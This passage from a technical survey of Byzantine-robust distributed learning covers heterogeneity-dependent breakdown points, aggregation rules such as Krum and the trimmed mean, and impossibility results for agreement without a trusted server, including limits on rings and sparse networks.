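The proof exchanges roles again, this time with three groups. With seven participants and f = 2, the groups could be

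- two participants with the loss ½(θ − 100)², lowest at 100,
- three with the nearly flat loss θ²/2000, lowest at 0, and
- two with the loss ½θ², also lowest at 0.

In one scenario, the last two participants are Byzantine. The honest ones are the first two and the three with flat losses. The honest optimum, where their average loss is lowest, is θ = 99.85, because the flat losses barely affect where the minimum falls. In the other scenario, the first two are Byzantine and the honest optimum is 0. The Byzantine participants always act like honest ones with the listed losses, so the server receives identical messages in both scenarios. Whatever parameter it returns is at least 49.9 away from the honest optimum in one of them.

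Five of the seven participants are honest, but three of those five have data with almost no information about θ. That leaves two honest participants with informative data against two attackers, and the one-half proof applies to these four.

The value of B determines whether the condition allows such a case. Far from the optimum, a fraction p = f/(n − f) of the honest participants have a large gradient g, and the others have a gradient close to zero. The mean is then about p · g and the spread about p(1 − p) · ‖g‖², so the spread divided by the squared length of the mean is

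(1 − p)/p = (n − 2f)/f.

The losses can therefore be this lopsided if B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently if f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). With seven participants and f = 2, the threshold is B² = 1.5.

The proof makes the error arbitrarily large by repeatedly moving the lowest points apart while flattening the middle group. If the first group's lowest point moves from 100 to 1,000 and the flat losses become θ²/200,000, the unavoidable error is ten times larger. Both versions satisfy the condition with the same G² = 3 and B² = 1.5. G need not grow because the flat losses have only small gradients at the honest optimum, even when that optimum is far from their own lowest point.

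Below the limit, the flat losses cannot be arbitrarily flat, and the error stays finite. Allouah and colleagues show that the squared length of the honest gradient at the end of training can then still be at least

¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

The table gives the middle factor for 100 participants. Its first column repeats the floor on κ.

| f | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
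| 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 6.0 |
| 33 | 0.97 | 33 | unbounded |
| 45 | 4.5 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 49 | 24.5 | unbounded | unbounded |

At f = 10 the differences are small. With few adversaries, most of the damage from heterogeneity comes from G² and little from B². Nearer the limit, a few more adversaries greatly increase the damage.

The theorem is about the worst problem in a class. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) restates it as the claim that, for any algorithm, there exist quadratic losses on which it fails. A particular problem with B² = 2 may tolerate more than one quarter adversaries if its losses are arranged more favorably, but knowing B alone is not enough to guarantee this.

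### When a robust rule still makes progress

An impossibility result leaves open whether any algorithm reaches the limit. To answer this, Allouah and colleagues analyse gradient descent with a robust rule, and the core of the argument is short. Let L bound how quickly the gradient of the average honest loss can change, and let the step size be 1/L. In one round, that loss then falls by at least

(1/2L) · (‖ḡ‖² − squared error of the rule).

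By the definition of κ, the squared error is at most κ times the honest spread, which (G, B)-dissimilarity limits to G² + B²‖ḡ‖². The loss therefore falls by at least

(1/2L) · ((1 − κB²) · ‖ḡ‖² − κG²).

If κB² is below 1, training is certain to make progress while ‖ḡ‖² exceeds κG²/(1 − κB²). If κB² is 1 or more, the bound doesn't guarantee any progress, because the rule's error could be as large as the gradient however far the model is from the optimum.

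The smallest coefficient κ that any rule could have is f/(n − 2f). With that value, the requirement κB² < 1 becomes f · B² < n − 2f, or f/n < 1/(2 + B²). The guarantee would then hold up to the exact limit set by the impossibility proof.

No known rule has that coefficient, however, and the gap is wide in practice. For B² = 2, a rule needs κ below 0.5. With 100 participants, the proven bound for the trimmed mean stays below 0.5 up to f = 6, whereas the impossibility result applies from f = 25. Whether the trimmed mean tolerates 7 to 24 adversaries depends on how far its actual κ is below the proven bound. At f = 10, the proven bounds allow B² up to about 1.2 for the trimmed mean, 0.4 for Multi-Krum and 0.15 for Krum, while an optimal rule would allow up to 8.

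The factor 1 − κB² also slows training. If κB² is 0.9, the guaranteed progress per round far from the optimum is a tenth of what it would be with exact averaging. Allouah and colleagues also saw a slowdown in their experiments, and they leave open whether every robust algorithm must have one.

### A breakdown at one quarter

*Robust Distributed Learning* also contains a test in which the usual rules fail when well under half the participants are Byzantine. Ten honest participants each held MNIST images of a different digit. Between one and nine Byzantine participants joined them and used a sign-flipping attack, which in its basic form sends a gradient with its direction reversed. The model was logistic regression, a linear classifier, and training ran for 500 steps on a tenth of the dataset. The server mixed each vector with its nearest neighbours and then applied the trimmed mean, Krum,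 the median or the geometric median.

All four rules consistently failed to converge once the Byzantine share exceeded one quarter. The test always had ten honest participants, so three attackers made up 23 per cent of the total and four made up 29 per cent. The threshold could lie anywhere between those two shares.

This division of the data is about as hard as possible for a majority-based rule. Only one participant has examples of the digit 7, so its gradient is an outlier. A rule that discounts that gradient also discounts the only training signal for 7s.

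A breakdown at exactly one quarter would correspond to B² = 2, but the paper reports no measured value of B for this task, so the match with the formula is unchecked. The test also used only one attack and showed only that four rules with mixing fail, whereas the theorem covers all algorithms. It does show that the old figure of one half overstated the fraction of adversaries these rules can tolerate.

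One quarter is not a universal limit either. In another test by Allouah and colleagues, seven honest participants, each holding one data point, trained a linear regression model alongside three Byzantine participants. The trimmed mean with mixing converged under four attacks, although 30 per cent of the participants were Byzantine and no two honest participants had any data in common.

Estimating G and B for a real task is difficult because the condition must hold for every possible θ. For the MNIST task, Allouah and colleagues instead measured the honest gradients at 101 points on a straight line between the optimum and a very distant start, then chose the pair (G, B) that gave the smallest error bound. The older assumption, which uses G alone, gave a far larger bound, too large to be useful. Because the 101 points lie on a single line in a space of hundreds of dimensions, this method may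 well underestimate both G and B.

### False updates inside the honest spread

Below the breakdown point, attackers can still spoil the result with inconspicuous vectors, as the copying attack on Krum did in a single round. The damage can be worse over many rounds, because the definition of κ allows a squared error of up to κ times the honest spread in every round and doesn't restrict the error's direction.

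Suppose the model in the running example has reached the honest optimum. The honest gradients now average zero but differ as much as before: −0.23, −0.08, −0.03, 0.07 and 0.27. If both Byzantine participants copy the 0.27, the median is 0.07 and Krum returns 0.27, so the server moves the model away from the optimum even though every number it received lies within the honest range. If the honest gradients keep differing in this way, the model stops moving only where their mean is −0.07 (with the median) or −0.27 (with Krum), because the aggregation rule's output is zero there.

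Sampling noise does less harm because its direction changes from round to round, so most of it cancels over time. An attacker's error can have the same sign every round. Ruan and colleagues use this idea to prove that their error bounds are tight. They construct a rule that makes an error of the permitted size in every round, and the errors add up to a steady drift, as if the server were minimising a slightly different loss.

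If honest participants have the same data and compute exact gradients, their vectors are identical, and an adversary cannot hide a false vector among them. If their data are similar but they compute gradients from small samples, an adversary can hide only in the sampling noise. According to Ruan and colleagues, *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that this noise alone forces an error of order (f/n) · σ² on any permutation-invariant method, where σ² is the variance of the noise. A permutation-invariant method gives the same result if participants swap their messages in any round, so it cannot detect that one participant has been off in the same direction for the last hundred rounds.

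### Momentum removes the noise but not the differences

One reply is to let each participant average its own gradients over time. With local momentum, participant i keeps a running vector m_i and sends it in place of the latest gradient g_i:

m_i ← β · m_i + (1 − β) · g_i

where β is a number between 0 and 1. A value close to 1 gives the average a long memory. If the noise is independent from round to round and the model moves slowly, the variance of the noise shrinks by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for β = 0.9. If all the differences in the running example were noise, the honest values would then lie about 4.4 times closer together, and the attackers who shifted Krum's output by 0.27 could shift it by only about 0.06.

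Heterogeneity survives the averaging. A participant whose data differ from everyone else's has a different gradient every time, and the average of many such gradients is just as different. Ruan and colleagues work this out under (G, B)-dissimilarity. Leaving out constants, the squared gradient length that remains after long training is at most

- κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²) without momentum, and
- κG²/(1 − κB²) with momentum.

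In the theorem for momentum, the memory gets longer and the steps get smaller as the planned number of rounds T increases, and the noise term shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Momentum does not speed up convergence or relax the requirement that κB² stay below a constant.

Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds. For any κ and B with κB² < 1, there is a problem and a rule with coefficient κ for which the error is of this order. κ is therefore the right quantity to worry about when nothing else is known about a rule. But they built the rule in their proof to be as harmful as its coefficient permits, so other rules, such as the trimmed mean, need not perform as badly.

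Their experiments first test the two sources of spread separately. They divided MNIST among 17 participants and trained a small neural network, at first with no attackers. With very uneven data and batches of 64 examples, which kept noise low, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging. With similar data and batches of a single example, the rules did much worse than averaging without momentum and about as well with it. They then combined uneven data with single-example batches and made four of the 17 participants Byzantine. Momentum helped against all three attacks they tried, including one known as "a little is enough", but the results were still worse than those of an ideal server that averages only the honest vectors. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, showed the same pattern.

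A robust rule loses accuracy even when nobody attacks. Suppose all 100 participants are honest, 90 of them send 0, and the ten with unusual data send 1. A rule prepared for f = 10 must return 0, since the ten could be Byzantine, but the true mean is 0.1. The squared error is one ninth of the variance, or f/(n − f) in general, a lower bound that Ruan and colleagues cite from Yang and colleagues (2025). The ten participants have no influence on the model in this case, so choosing a high f as a precaution harms participants with rare data.

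Variance reduction methods, which use previously computed gradients to cancel sampling noise, have the same limitation as momentum. Allouah and colleagues judge that these methods can close the loophole when honest workers' data are alike but help little when the data differ.

### Making honest gradients more alike

Neither technique reduces heterogeneity, so some recent work examines where B comes from and whether the differences can be reduced. Toso and colleagues challenge the lower breakdown point most directly, by calculating B for regression instead of assuming a value. In their linear model, B² is proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each participant draws per round. With large enough batches, κB² drops below any threshold, so a rule with any fixed κ works, and the only remaining limit on the fraction of adversaries is one half.

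This does not contradict the theorem about 1/(2 + B²), because Toso and colleagues assume that every honest participant's inputs have the identity as their covariance matrix, which means that no direction in the data varies more than any other. The honest losses then all have the same curvature, and their gradients differ only by constants, apart from sampling error, which shrinks with more samples. The impossibility proof relies on some honest losses being steeply curved and others nearly flat, which the assumption rules out. Together, the two results suggest that, in linear regression at least, the breakdown point falls below one half because the honest losses differ in curvature. Differences in the participants' best parameters only add to G and to the final error.

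The assumption that all honest participants draw their inputs from one distribution is strong outside regression. It clearly did not hold in the MNIST test with one digit per participant. Toso and colleagues extend their result to nonlinear models, but they still rely on this assumption, and the required batch size grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A network with millions of parameters would therefore need a lot of fresh data for every step. They leave the more common case, in which each participant reuses a fixed dataset, to future work.

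*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* also gives an alternative bound on B² that depends on how similar the participants' Hessians are. A Hessian is the matrix of a loss's second derivatives, which describes the loss's curvature. This bound could be useful when participants have different labels but similar inputs.

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) instead changes the loss that participants minimise. Each participant reweights its examples so that a given class has the same weight for everyone, however common it is in their own data. As the number of examples grows, the differences between the honest gradients vanish. This result assumes that all participants share the same average gradient for each class, so images of the digit 7, for example, must look much the same wherever they come from.

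The participants' own contributions help to set the common class weights, so attackers can distort these weights as well. The paper shows that attackers do the most damage by putting all their weight on the class that the honest participants weight least. Reweighting also cannot make up for missing classes. A participant that holds only 7s has no 3s to count more heavily, so the method could not have made the gradients alike in the test where the four rules failed.

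## Without a trusted server: why the limit is one third

Without a server, but with a link between every two nodes, each of the seven nodes in the running example sends its number to the other six and applies the aggregation rule itself. If every node sent the same number to all the others, all seven would hold the same set of numbers and compute the same result as a server. A Byzantine node can prevent this by equivocating, which means sending different numbers to different nodes.

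Suppose the two Byzantine nodes send 100 to three of the honest nodes and −100 to the other two. Using the median, the first three get 1.1 and the other two get 0.95. Both results lie within the honest range, but the honest nodes now disagree. Repeating the exchange does not bring them together, because the attackers can send the same values in every round and keep the medians at 1.1 and 0.95. Even a single attacker can keep six honest nodes apart in this way if those six start evenly split between two values.

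The trimmed mean does better, giving 1.13 and 0.92 in the first round and 1.13 and 0.99 in the second, and the gap keeps closing. Whatever the Byzantine nodes send, a node's trimmed mean lies between the average of the n − 2f smallest honest values and the average of the n − 2f largest. These two averages differ by at most f/(n − 2f) times the honest range, so each round multiplies the range by that factor or less. For seven nodes and f = 2, the factor is 2/3. At n = 3f it is 1, and the range may not shrink. If three of nine nodes are Byzantine and the six honest ones are evenly split between 0 and 1, the Byzantine nodes can keep them at 0 and 1 forever.

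That calculation covers only one rule, but no protocol can guarantee agreement if a third or more of the nodes are Byzantine and messages carry no signatures. This holds even if the nodes compare what they heard to try to work out who lied.

### Three nodes and one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, illustrate the problem with three processors, A, B and C. C tells A that its value is 1 and tells B that its value is 2. When A and B compare notes, A learns that B claims to have heard 2. There are two possible explanations:

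- C is honest and sent 1 to both, and B is lying about it.
- C is Byzantine, and B is telling the truth.

A receives the same messages whether or not C is honest. If C is honest, A has to record 1 as C's value, so it has to record 1 in both cases. By the same reasoning, B has to record 2. More rounds of messages do not help, because B could have invented anything it reports about C, and C can keep telling each of them that the other is lying.

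A fourth node, D, resolves this. Suppose D is honest and C sends 1 to A but 2 to B and D. Each of the three honest nodes then has three reports of C's value, one directly from C and two relayed by the others. All three find a majority for 2. If C sends three different values, no honest node finds a majority and they all record the same default. If C is honest and D lies about what it received, A and B each have two true reports and one false one.

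For larger f, Pease and colleagues use f + 1 rounds of relaying and prove that their procedure works whenever n > 3f. Every honest node gets the same list of n values, in which the honest nodes' entries are correct, and can then apply any filtering rule to it. Krum or the median would return the same vector at every honest node, with the same guarantees as on a trusted server.

The procedure requires many messages. In the version that Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) give in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, distributing one node's value among seven nodes with f = 2 takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages. Sharing all seven values takes 1,092, compared with 42 for a plain exchange, and in training each message could be a whole gradient.

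### Three kinds of agreement

Training may not need identical results at every node, so it helps to distinguish three goals.

- **Exact agreement:** all honest nodes output the same value. If their inputs are all equal, the output is that common input.
- **Approximate agreement:** the honest outputs lie as close together as desired, and within the range of the honest inputs.
- **Averaging agreement:** the honest outputs lie as close together as desired, and near the mean of the honest inputs.

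The third goal, C-averaging agreement, comes from *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020). Let Δ be the honest diameter, the largest distance between two honest inputs. A deterministic protocol achieves C-averaging agreement if, for any whole number N, it can bring the honest outputs to within Δ/2^N of each other while keeping their mean within C · Δ of the mean of the honest inputs. The constant C must not depend on N or on the inputs.

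In the running example Δ is 0.5 and the honest mean is 1.03. Approximate agreement would allow every node to settle on 1.3, the largest honest value. Averaging agreement with C = 0.2 would require the mean output to lie within 0.1 of 1.03.

Training needs averaging agreement. The ideal update is the honest mean, so each node's update should be close to it. The honest nodes must also keep their models close together, because the average of two good neural networks can be a bad one, and a gradient computed for one model may be useless for a very different one. The models need not be identical, since a smooth loss has nearly the same gradient at nearby points.

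Approximate agreement requires as many nodes as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues show this for three generals who need to attack within ten minutes of one another. If they could do so despite one traitor, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack or retreat. The commander would send 1:00 for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants' times would be within ten minutes of each other, so they could never make opposite decisions from the times alone. Exact agreement is impossible for three generals with one traitor, so approximate agreement is too.

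### The proof for n ≤ 3f

Pease and colleagues proved the general limit by constructing, message by message, three situations that honest nodes cannot tell apart. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) gave a later form of the proof in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, which joins copies of the system in a larger loop and covers all three kinds of agreement at once.

Suppose some protocol works for three nodes, A, B and C, with one of them Byzantine. Take two copies of each node's program and connect them in a ring of six:

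A – B – C – A′ – B′ – C′ – (back to A)

Every program has one neighbour of each of the other two types, as in the three-node system, so it cannot detect that it is in a larger ring. A, B and C receive the input 0, A′, B′ and C′ receive the input 100, and all six run the protocol faithfully.

The protocol was not designed for this ring, but any two neighbours receive exactly the messages they could receive as the honest pair in a three-node system whose third node is Byzantine and imitates the other four programs. The protocol's guarantees therefore apply to every neighbouring pair.

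1. B and C both have the input 0. All honest inputs are equal, so both must output 0.
2. A′ and B′ both have the input 100, so both must output 100.
3. C and A′ are also neighbours. One has the input 0 and the other 100, and the protocol must bring their outputs closer together than that.

But C outputs 0 and A′ outputs 100, so the protocol cannot exist.

For larger systems with n ≤ 3f, we can divide the nodes into three groups of at most f and have each of the three nodes above simulate one group. A protocol for n nodes would then give a protocol for three, which is impossible.

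The proof uses only two properties. When all honest inputs are equal, the outputs equal that common input. Otherwise, the outputs can be brought closer together than the inputs. Exact, approximate and averaging agreement all have both properties. Averaging agreement has the first because Δ is zero when the inputs are equal, so C · Δ is zero for any C. The proof does not limit computing power or the number of rounds, and it applies even if every message arrives on time.

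The argument for the one-third limit does not depend on how a node combines its inputs, so it applies equally to protocols that use Krum, the median or any other rule. With 40 Byzantine nodes out of 100 and no signatures, the median at each honest node would still have a bounded error, since 40 is less than half, but the honest nodes would have no guarantee of reaching the same result. This limit is unrelated to the one-third limit that applies with a server when heterogeneity gives B² = 1. Gaucher and colleagues extend the limit from complete networks to sparse ones, where it depends on algebraic connectivity.

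### Learning without a server is averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that training without a server and averaging agreement are equivalent problems. Let K be the largest difference between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same parameters. They define an algorithm as achieving C-collaborative learning if the honest nodes' models end up as close together as desired and the gradient of the average honest loss, at the mean of those models, has length at most about C · K.

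To train with an averaging agreement protocol, the nodes repeat four steps.

1. Each node computes a gradient at its own parameters.
2. The nodes run the protocol on these gradients, demanding closer agreement as training goes on.
3. Each node takes a step along its own output from the protocol.
4. The nodes run the protocol again, this time on their parameters, which at least halves the distances between them.

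Without the last step, small differences between the steps could accumulate and the models would drift apart.

To prove the other direction, suppose the nodes have a learning algorithm and want to average the vectors x₁, x₂ and so on. Node j uses the loss ½‖θ − x_j‖², which has the gradient θ − x_j. The gradients of two nodes always differ by the difference between their vectors, so K equals the honest diameter Δ. The gradient of the average honest loss is θ minus the honest mean, so if its length is at most C · K, θ lies within C · Δ of that mean. In the running example, the nodes would train a one-parameter model with losses that are lowest at 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and would end up near 1.03.

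Every impossibility result for averaging agreement therefore applies to learning, including the limit of one third. The equivalence requires K to be above zero, because if all honest nodes had the same loss and could compute its exact gradient, they could start from the same parameters, ignore every other node and still arrive at the same model.

K also has the weakness of the older heterogeneity assumption. K is infinite even for the two least-squares losses ½θ² and ½, so the learning guarantee is vacuous.

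El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two protocols, both for networks in which messages can take arbitrarily long.

*Minimum-diameter averaging* needs n ≥ 6f + 1. Each node waits for a fixed number of vectors, finds the most compact group that leaves out f of them, and averages that group. The nodes repeat this until their values are close enough. The time to find this group grows exponentially with the number of vectors. A node that trusts its own vector can instead discard the f vectors farthest from it, which is fast but requires n ≥ 7f + 1.

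The other protocol combines the trimmed mean with *reliable broadcast*, which forces each sender to commit to a single vector, and needs only n ≥ 3f + 1. At the core of a standard reliable broadcast, every node echoes the first value it receives from a sender and accepts a value only after more than (n + f)/2 nodes have echoed it. Any two groups of that size share more than f nodes, so they share at least one honest node. An honest node echoes only one value per sender, so two different values can't both be accepted. The honest nodes must also reach the threshold on their own, because the Byzantine ones may stay silent. That requires n − f > (n + f)/2, or n > 3f.

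With 100 nodes, minimum-diameter averaging tolerates up to 16 Byzantine nodes and the trimmed mean up to 33, but the trimmed mean has a weaker guarantee. At f = 10, the proven constant C is about 0.69 for minimum-diameter averaging and 4.2 for the trimmed mean, while no protocol for such networks can get below 0.22. The 4.2 is loose for a single parameter, because the trimmed mean then always stays within the range of the honest values and C can't exceed 1. It is more relevant for vectors with many coordinates, where small errors can add up.

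El-Mhamdi and colleagues also measured how much the protocols slowed training on image classification tasks. Compared with plain averaging between all nodes, the first protocol slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when the data were alike, and the slowdown was almost three times as large in the version for differing data. The trimmed-mean protocol slowed training by a little more than a factor of ten. In a test with seven nodes, both protocols produced much the same learning curve as plain averaging. The implementations weren't optimised, and the experiments were designed to measure overhead rather than resistance to attack.

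### Why staying within the honest range is too much to ask

Approximate agreement needs no more nodes than averaging agreement when the inputs are single numbers, but it can need far more when they are vectors. For vectors, the range of the honest inputs becomes their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the honest vectors with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The hull of three vectors that do not lie on a line is a triangle.

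Suppose four nodes hold the vectors (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the corners of a pyramid, and one of the four may be Byzantine. The node at (0, 0, 0) knows that it is honest but not which of the others is Byzantine, so its output must lie in all three triangles formed by its own corner and two of the others. These triangles meet only at its own corner. The same is true of the other three nodes, so each must keep its starting vector and they never agree. They fail even though four is more than 3f, and even if they all hold the same list of vectors.

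In general, when the vectors have d coordinates, d + 1 nodes cannot tolerate one adversary. For d ≥ 2, tolerating f adversaries requires n > (d + 1)f nodes. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a node may have to proceed without hearing from f of the others, and the requirement rises to n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1. This bound, associated with Nitin Vaidya and his co-authors, reduces to the familiar 3f + 1 when d = 1. A model with a million parameters would therefore need 1,000,003 nodes to tolerate a single adversary. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the known algorithm needs on the order of n^d computations at each node in every round.

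Learning avoids this requirement because averaging agreement allows outputs outside the hull. In the pyramid example, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean with f = 1 returns (0, 0, 0). If the node at that corner is Byzantine, the output lies outside the triangle formed by the three honest vectors. But it is only 0.58 away from their mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the honest diameter is 1.41, so averaging agreement with C = 0.41 allows it. Any point in the hull is within one diameter of the honest mean, so approximate agreement always gives averaging agreement with C = 1. Approximate agreement is the stricter goal, but the added strictness does little for training.

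### What signatures change

In the proof with six programs, the Byzantine node has to imitate four of them. When C and A′ are the honest pair, those four include other copies of A and C. If every message needs its author's signature, the Byzantine node cannot forge the honest nodes' signatures, and the proof no longer works.

In the three-node example, if C sends a signed 1 to A and a signed 2 to B, A and B can forward these messages to each other. Both then hold two conflicting values with C's signature. Only C could have produced those signatures, so A and B know that C is Byzantine and can both record the same default value for it.

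With more adversaries, one exchange may not be enough, because a Byzantine node could send a conflicting message to one honest node at the last moment. Lamport and colleagues therefore have every node add its signature when it forwards a value, and continue for f + 1 rounds. A value that arrives in the last round carries the signatures of its original sender and f relays. If the sender is Byzantine, at most f − 1 of the relays are too, so at least one relay is honest and has already sent the value to everyone. All honest nodes then end up with the same set of signed values for each sender.

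This works for any number of Byzantine nodes, but that doesn't mean training can tolerate any number, because an attacker can sign a harmful gradient and send the same one to everyone. The table shows the requirements in a complete network where messages arrive on time.

| Task | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Each node applies the median to what it receives, and the error is bounded but results may differ | n > 2f | n > 2f |
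| All honest nodes accept the same value from each sender, and the true one if the sender is honest | n > 3f | any f |
| Exact agreement, averaging agreement, or approximate agreement on single numbers | n > 3f | n > 2f |

The setting in the last row still needs an honest majority because the honest and Byzantine nodes could exchange roles, just as they could with a server. If f = 2 and two of four nodes hold 0 while the other two hold 100, each pair has to output its own value in case the other pair is Byzantine. The pairs therefore fail to agree even when all four nodes are honest. Signatures don't help, because every message is genuinely signed and no node equivocates. A node could fall back on its own gradient, which it trusts, but it would then be training alone.

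When a majority of the nodes are honest, signatures let them aggregate as a trusted server would. The nodes exchange signed vectors, obtain the same list, and apply the same rule to it. Heterogeneity lowers the limit below one half, as with a server, and in many dimensions the requirement for keeping the output inside the convex hull of the honest vectors still applies.

The difference between the last two rows also explains an apparent conflict between two figures. The commentary that Microsoft publishes with the paper by Pease and colleagues gives 2f + 1 as the number of nodes needed with signatures, whereas the paper itself allows any number of faults. The paper's result is about distributing every node's value consistently. At least 2f + 1 nodes are needed if they must then use those values to reach a result that reflects the honest inputs.

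El-Mhamdi and colleagues say their trimmed-mean protocol needs only n ≥ 2f + 1 when messages arrive on time. They must be assuming reliable broadcast, which is possible with so few nodes if messages are signed. It is impossible with unsigned messages, because the six-program proof applies even when messages arrive on time.

### When messages can be late

In a *synchronous* network, message delay has a known limit, so a node can tell when a message is missing. The algorithms of Pease, Lamport and their colleagues depend on this. In an *asynchronous* network, messages between honest nodes eventually arrive, but the delay has no limit, so a node cannot distinguish a silent Byzantine node from a slow honest one. If it waited for more than n − f values, counting its own, it might wait forever.

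The limit of one third then applies even with signatures. The proof divides the nodes into three groups, A, B and C, of at most f nodes each. Group A has input 0, group B has input 100, and group C is Byzantine. The network delays all messages between A and B.

1. C behaves towards A like an honest group with the input 0 that has not heard from B. For all A knows, B is Byzantine and silent, and every honest node has the input 0. A must eventually output 0.
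2. C behaves towards B like an honest group with the input 100 that has not heard from A. B must eventually output 100.
3. The delayed messages arrive after both groups have finished.

C has signed only its own messages, so it has forged nothing. Its conflicting signatures would expose it, but A and B receive them too late. The trimmed-mean protocol of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, which has a threshold of 3f + 1, is therefore the best possible for asynchronous networks in this respect, with or without signatures.

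Exact agreement is harder still in this setting. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson prove in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that any protocol for exact agreement might never finish, even if only one process is faulty. Averaging agreement avoids this problem because it lets the outputs differ slightly, which is one reason it suits training over unreliable connections.

One recent proposal gives up the guarantee of finishing instead. Gillespie (2026), in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, argues that approximate results are not good enough for rules such as Multi-Krum, which select some vectors and reject others. If two vectors have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one a node selects, and the result then jumps by an amount that does not shrink with the error. The nodes therefore circulate signed vectors and proofs of equivocation,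 each consisting of two conflicting signatures from the same sender for the same round. They exclude any sender with a valid proof against it and apply Multi-Krum to the remaining vectors in integer arithmetic. Once two honest nodes have received the same vectors and proofs, their results are identical bit for bit.

The prototype passed all 16 of its consistency checks, but only three of its ten nodes were Byzantine, so it was not tested above one third. Multi-Krum's own guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 vectors. The signatures require a trusted register of everyone's keys, and an attacker who steals an honest node's key can equivocate in its name and get it permanently excluded. The guarantee also covers the result of a single round, not a whole training run. An attacker who controls message delivery can delay agreement indefinitely, and a node cannot know whether another vector or proof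 is still on its way.

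## Why a ring defeats local majorities

In the networks without a server discussed so far, every node is linked directly to every other node. Many real networks have far fewer links. An honest majority among all participants then guarantees little, because each node receives values only from its neighbours. The clearest case is the ring, where each node has two neighbours.

### A ring with no adversaries

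On a ring, each node combines three values, its own and those of its two neighbours. With f = 1, the 2017 version of Krum needs at least five inputs and Bulyan needs seven. With only three, Krum has no nearby values left to use in scoring each input. The trimmed mean becomes the median of the three values.

Suppose six honest nodes hold 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, in that order around the ring. Each node has at least one neighbour with the same value, so the median of its three values is the value it already holds. No node changes its value in the first round or any later one. The two halves never agree, even though there is no adversary. Plain averaging would bring all six nodes to 0.5.

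The same thing can happen when all the values differ. Suppose the five honest numbers from the running example, 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, sit in that order on a ring. The median of three changes a value only if it is higher or lower than both neighbours. In the first round, 1.3 falls to 1.1 and 0.8 rises to 0.95. The nodes then hold 0.95, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, and these values no longer change.

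Starting from identical models does not help either. Suppose the six nodes train a one-parameter model, three with the loss ½θ² and three with the loss ½(θ − 1)². All six start at 0.5, which minimises their total loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes one half to 0.45 and the other to 0.55. From then on, every node has a neighbour with the same model as its own, so the median is that model and the other half has no influence. The halves converge to 0 and 1, just as they would if there were no links between them.

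### One Byzantine node, then two

A single Byzantine node can preserve a disagreement that the median would otherwise remove. Suppose six honest nodes hold 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and a seventh node completes the ring between the 1 and the first 0. If the seventh node were honest and held 0, the node with the 1 would have two neighbours at 0 and would switch to 0 in the first round. A Byzantine node can instead keep sending 1 to the neighbour that holds 1 and 0 to the neighbour that holds 0, so both keep their values forever.

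Letting nodes forward each other's messages would solve the problem of the ring with 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 if there were no adversaries, because every node would learn all six values. A single Byzantine node at one of the two borders between the halves can prevent this. The nodes that hold 0 receive reports about the other half from both directions. Reports that cross the honest border contain ones, but the Byzantine node replaces the ones with zeros in the reports it forwards. The nodes cannot tell which reports are true, because either border could be the dishonest one.

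Two Byzantine nodes can cut a ring of 100, though they make up only 2 per cent of it. If they are not adjacent, they divide the 98 honest nodes into two arcs, and every message between the arcs has to pass through one of them. They can separate the arcs by forwarding nothing, without sending any false values. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) points out that training on everyone's data is impossible once the honest nodes no longer form a connected network. The attackers hardly need to choose their positions, because two nodes picked at random from this ring have a 98 per cent chance of being non-adjacent.

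Extra links between nearby nodes raise the number of attackers needed, but that number does not grow with the length of the ring. Suppose each of 1,000 nodes has links to the five nearest nodes on either side, and every node discards the four highest and the four lowest values it receives (f = 4). One long arc holds 0 and the other holds 1, with two Byzantine nodes at each border. The last honest node in the arc holding 0 receives five zeros from its own arc, three ones from across the border, and two values from the Byzantine nodes. If they send 0, it discards all three ones and stays at 0. If they also send 1 to the other arc, that arc stays at 1, so the arcs never agree, although only 0.4 per cent of the nodes are Byzantine. Ten Byzantine nodes, five in a row at each border, would leave no links between the honest nodes of the two arcs.

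### How many separate routes any algorithm needs

The connectivity of a network is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits it. A ring has connectivity 2. Dolev (1982) proved in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that exact agreement is possible with unsigned messages if and only if f is less than one third of the number of nodes and less than half of the connectivity. The second condition requires a connectivity of at least 2f + 1. It applies to every algorithm, however much the nodes remember or compute, because it concerns whether reliable information can get from one honest node to another. Fischer and colleagues extended this condition to approximate agreement with a proof that joins copies of a system.

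For f = 1, the condition requires a connectivity of 3. A ring of any length has a connectivity of only 2, so it tolerates no Byzantine nodes. With seven nodes and f = 2, every node needs links to at least five of the other six, so the network needs at least 18 of the 21 possible links.

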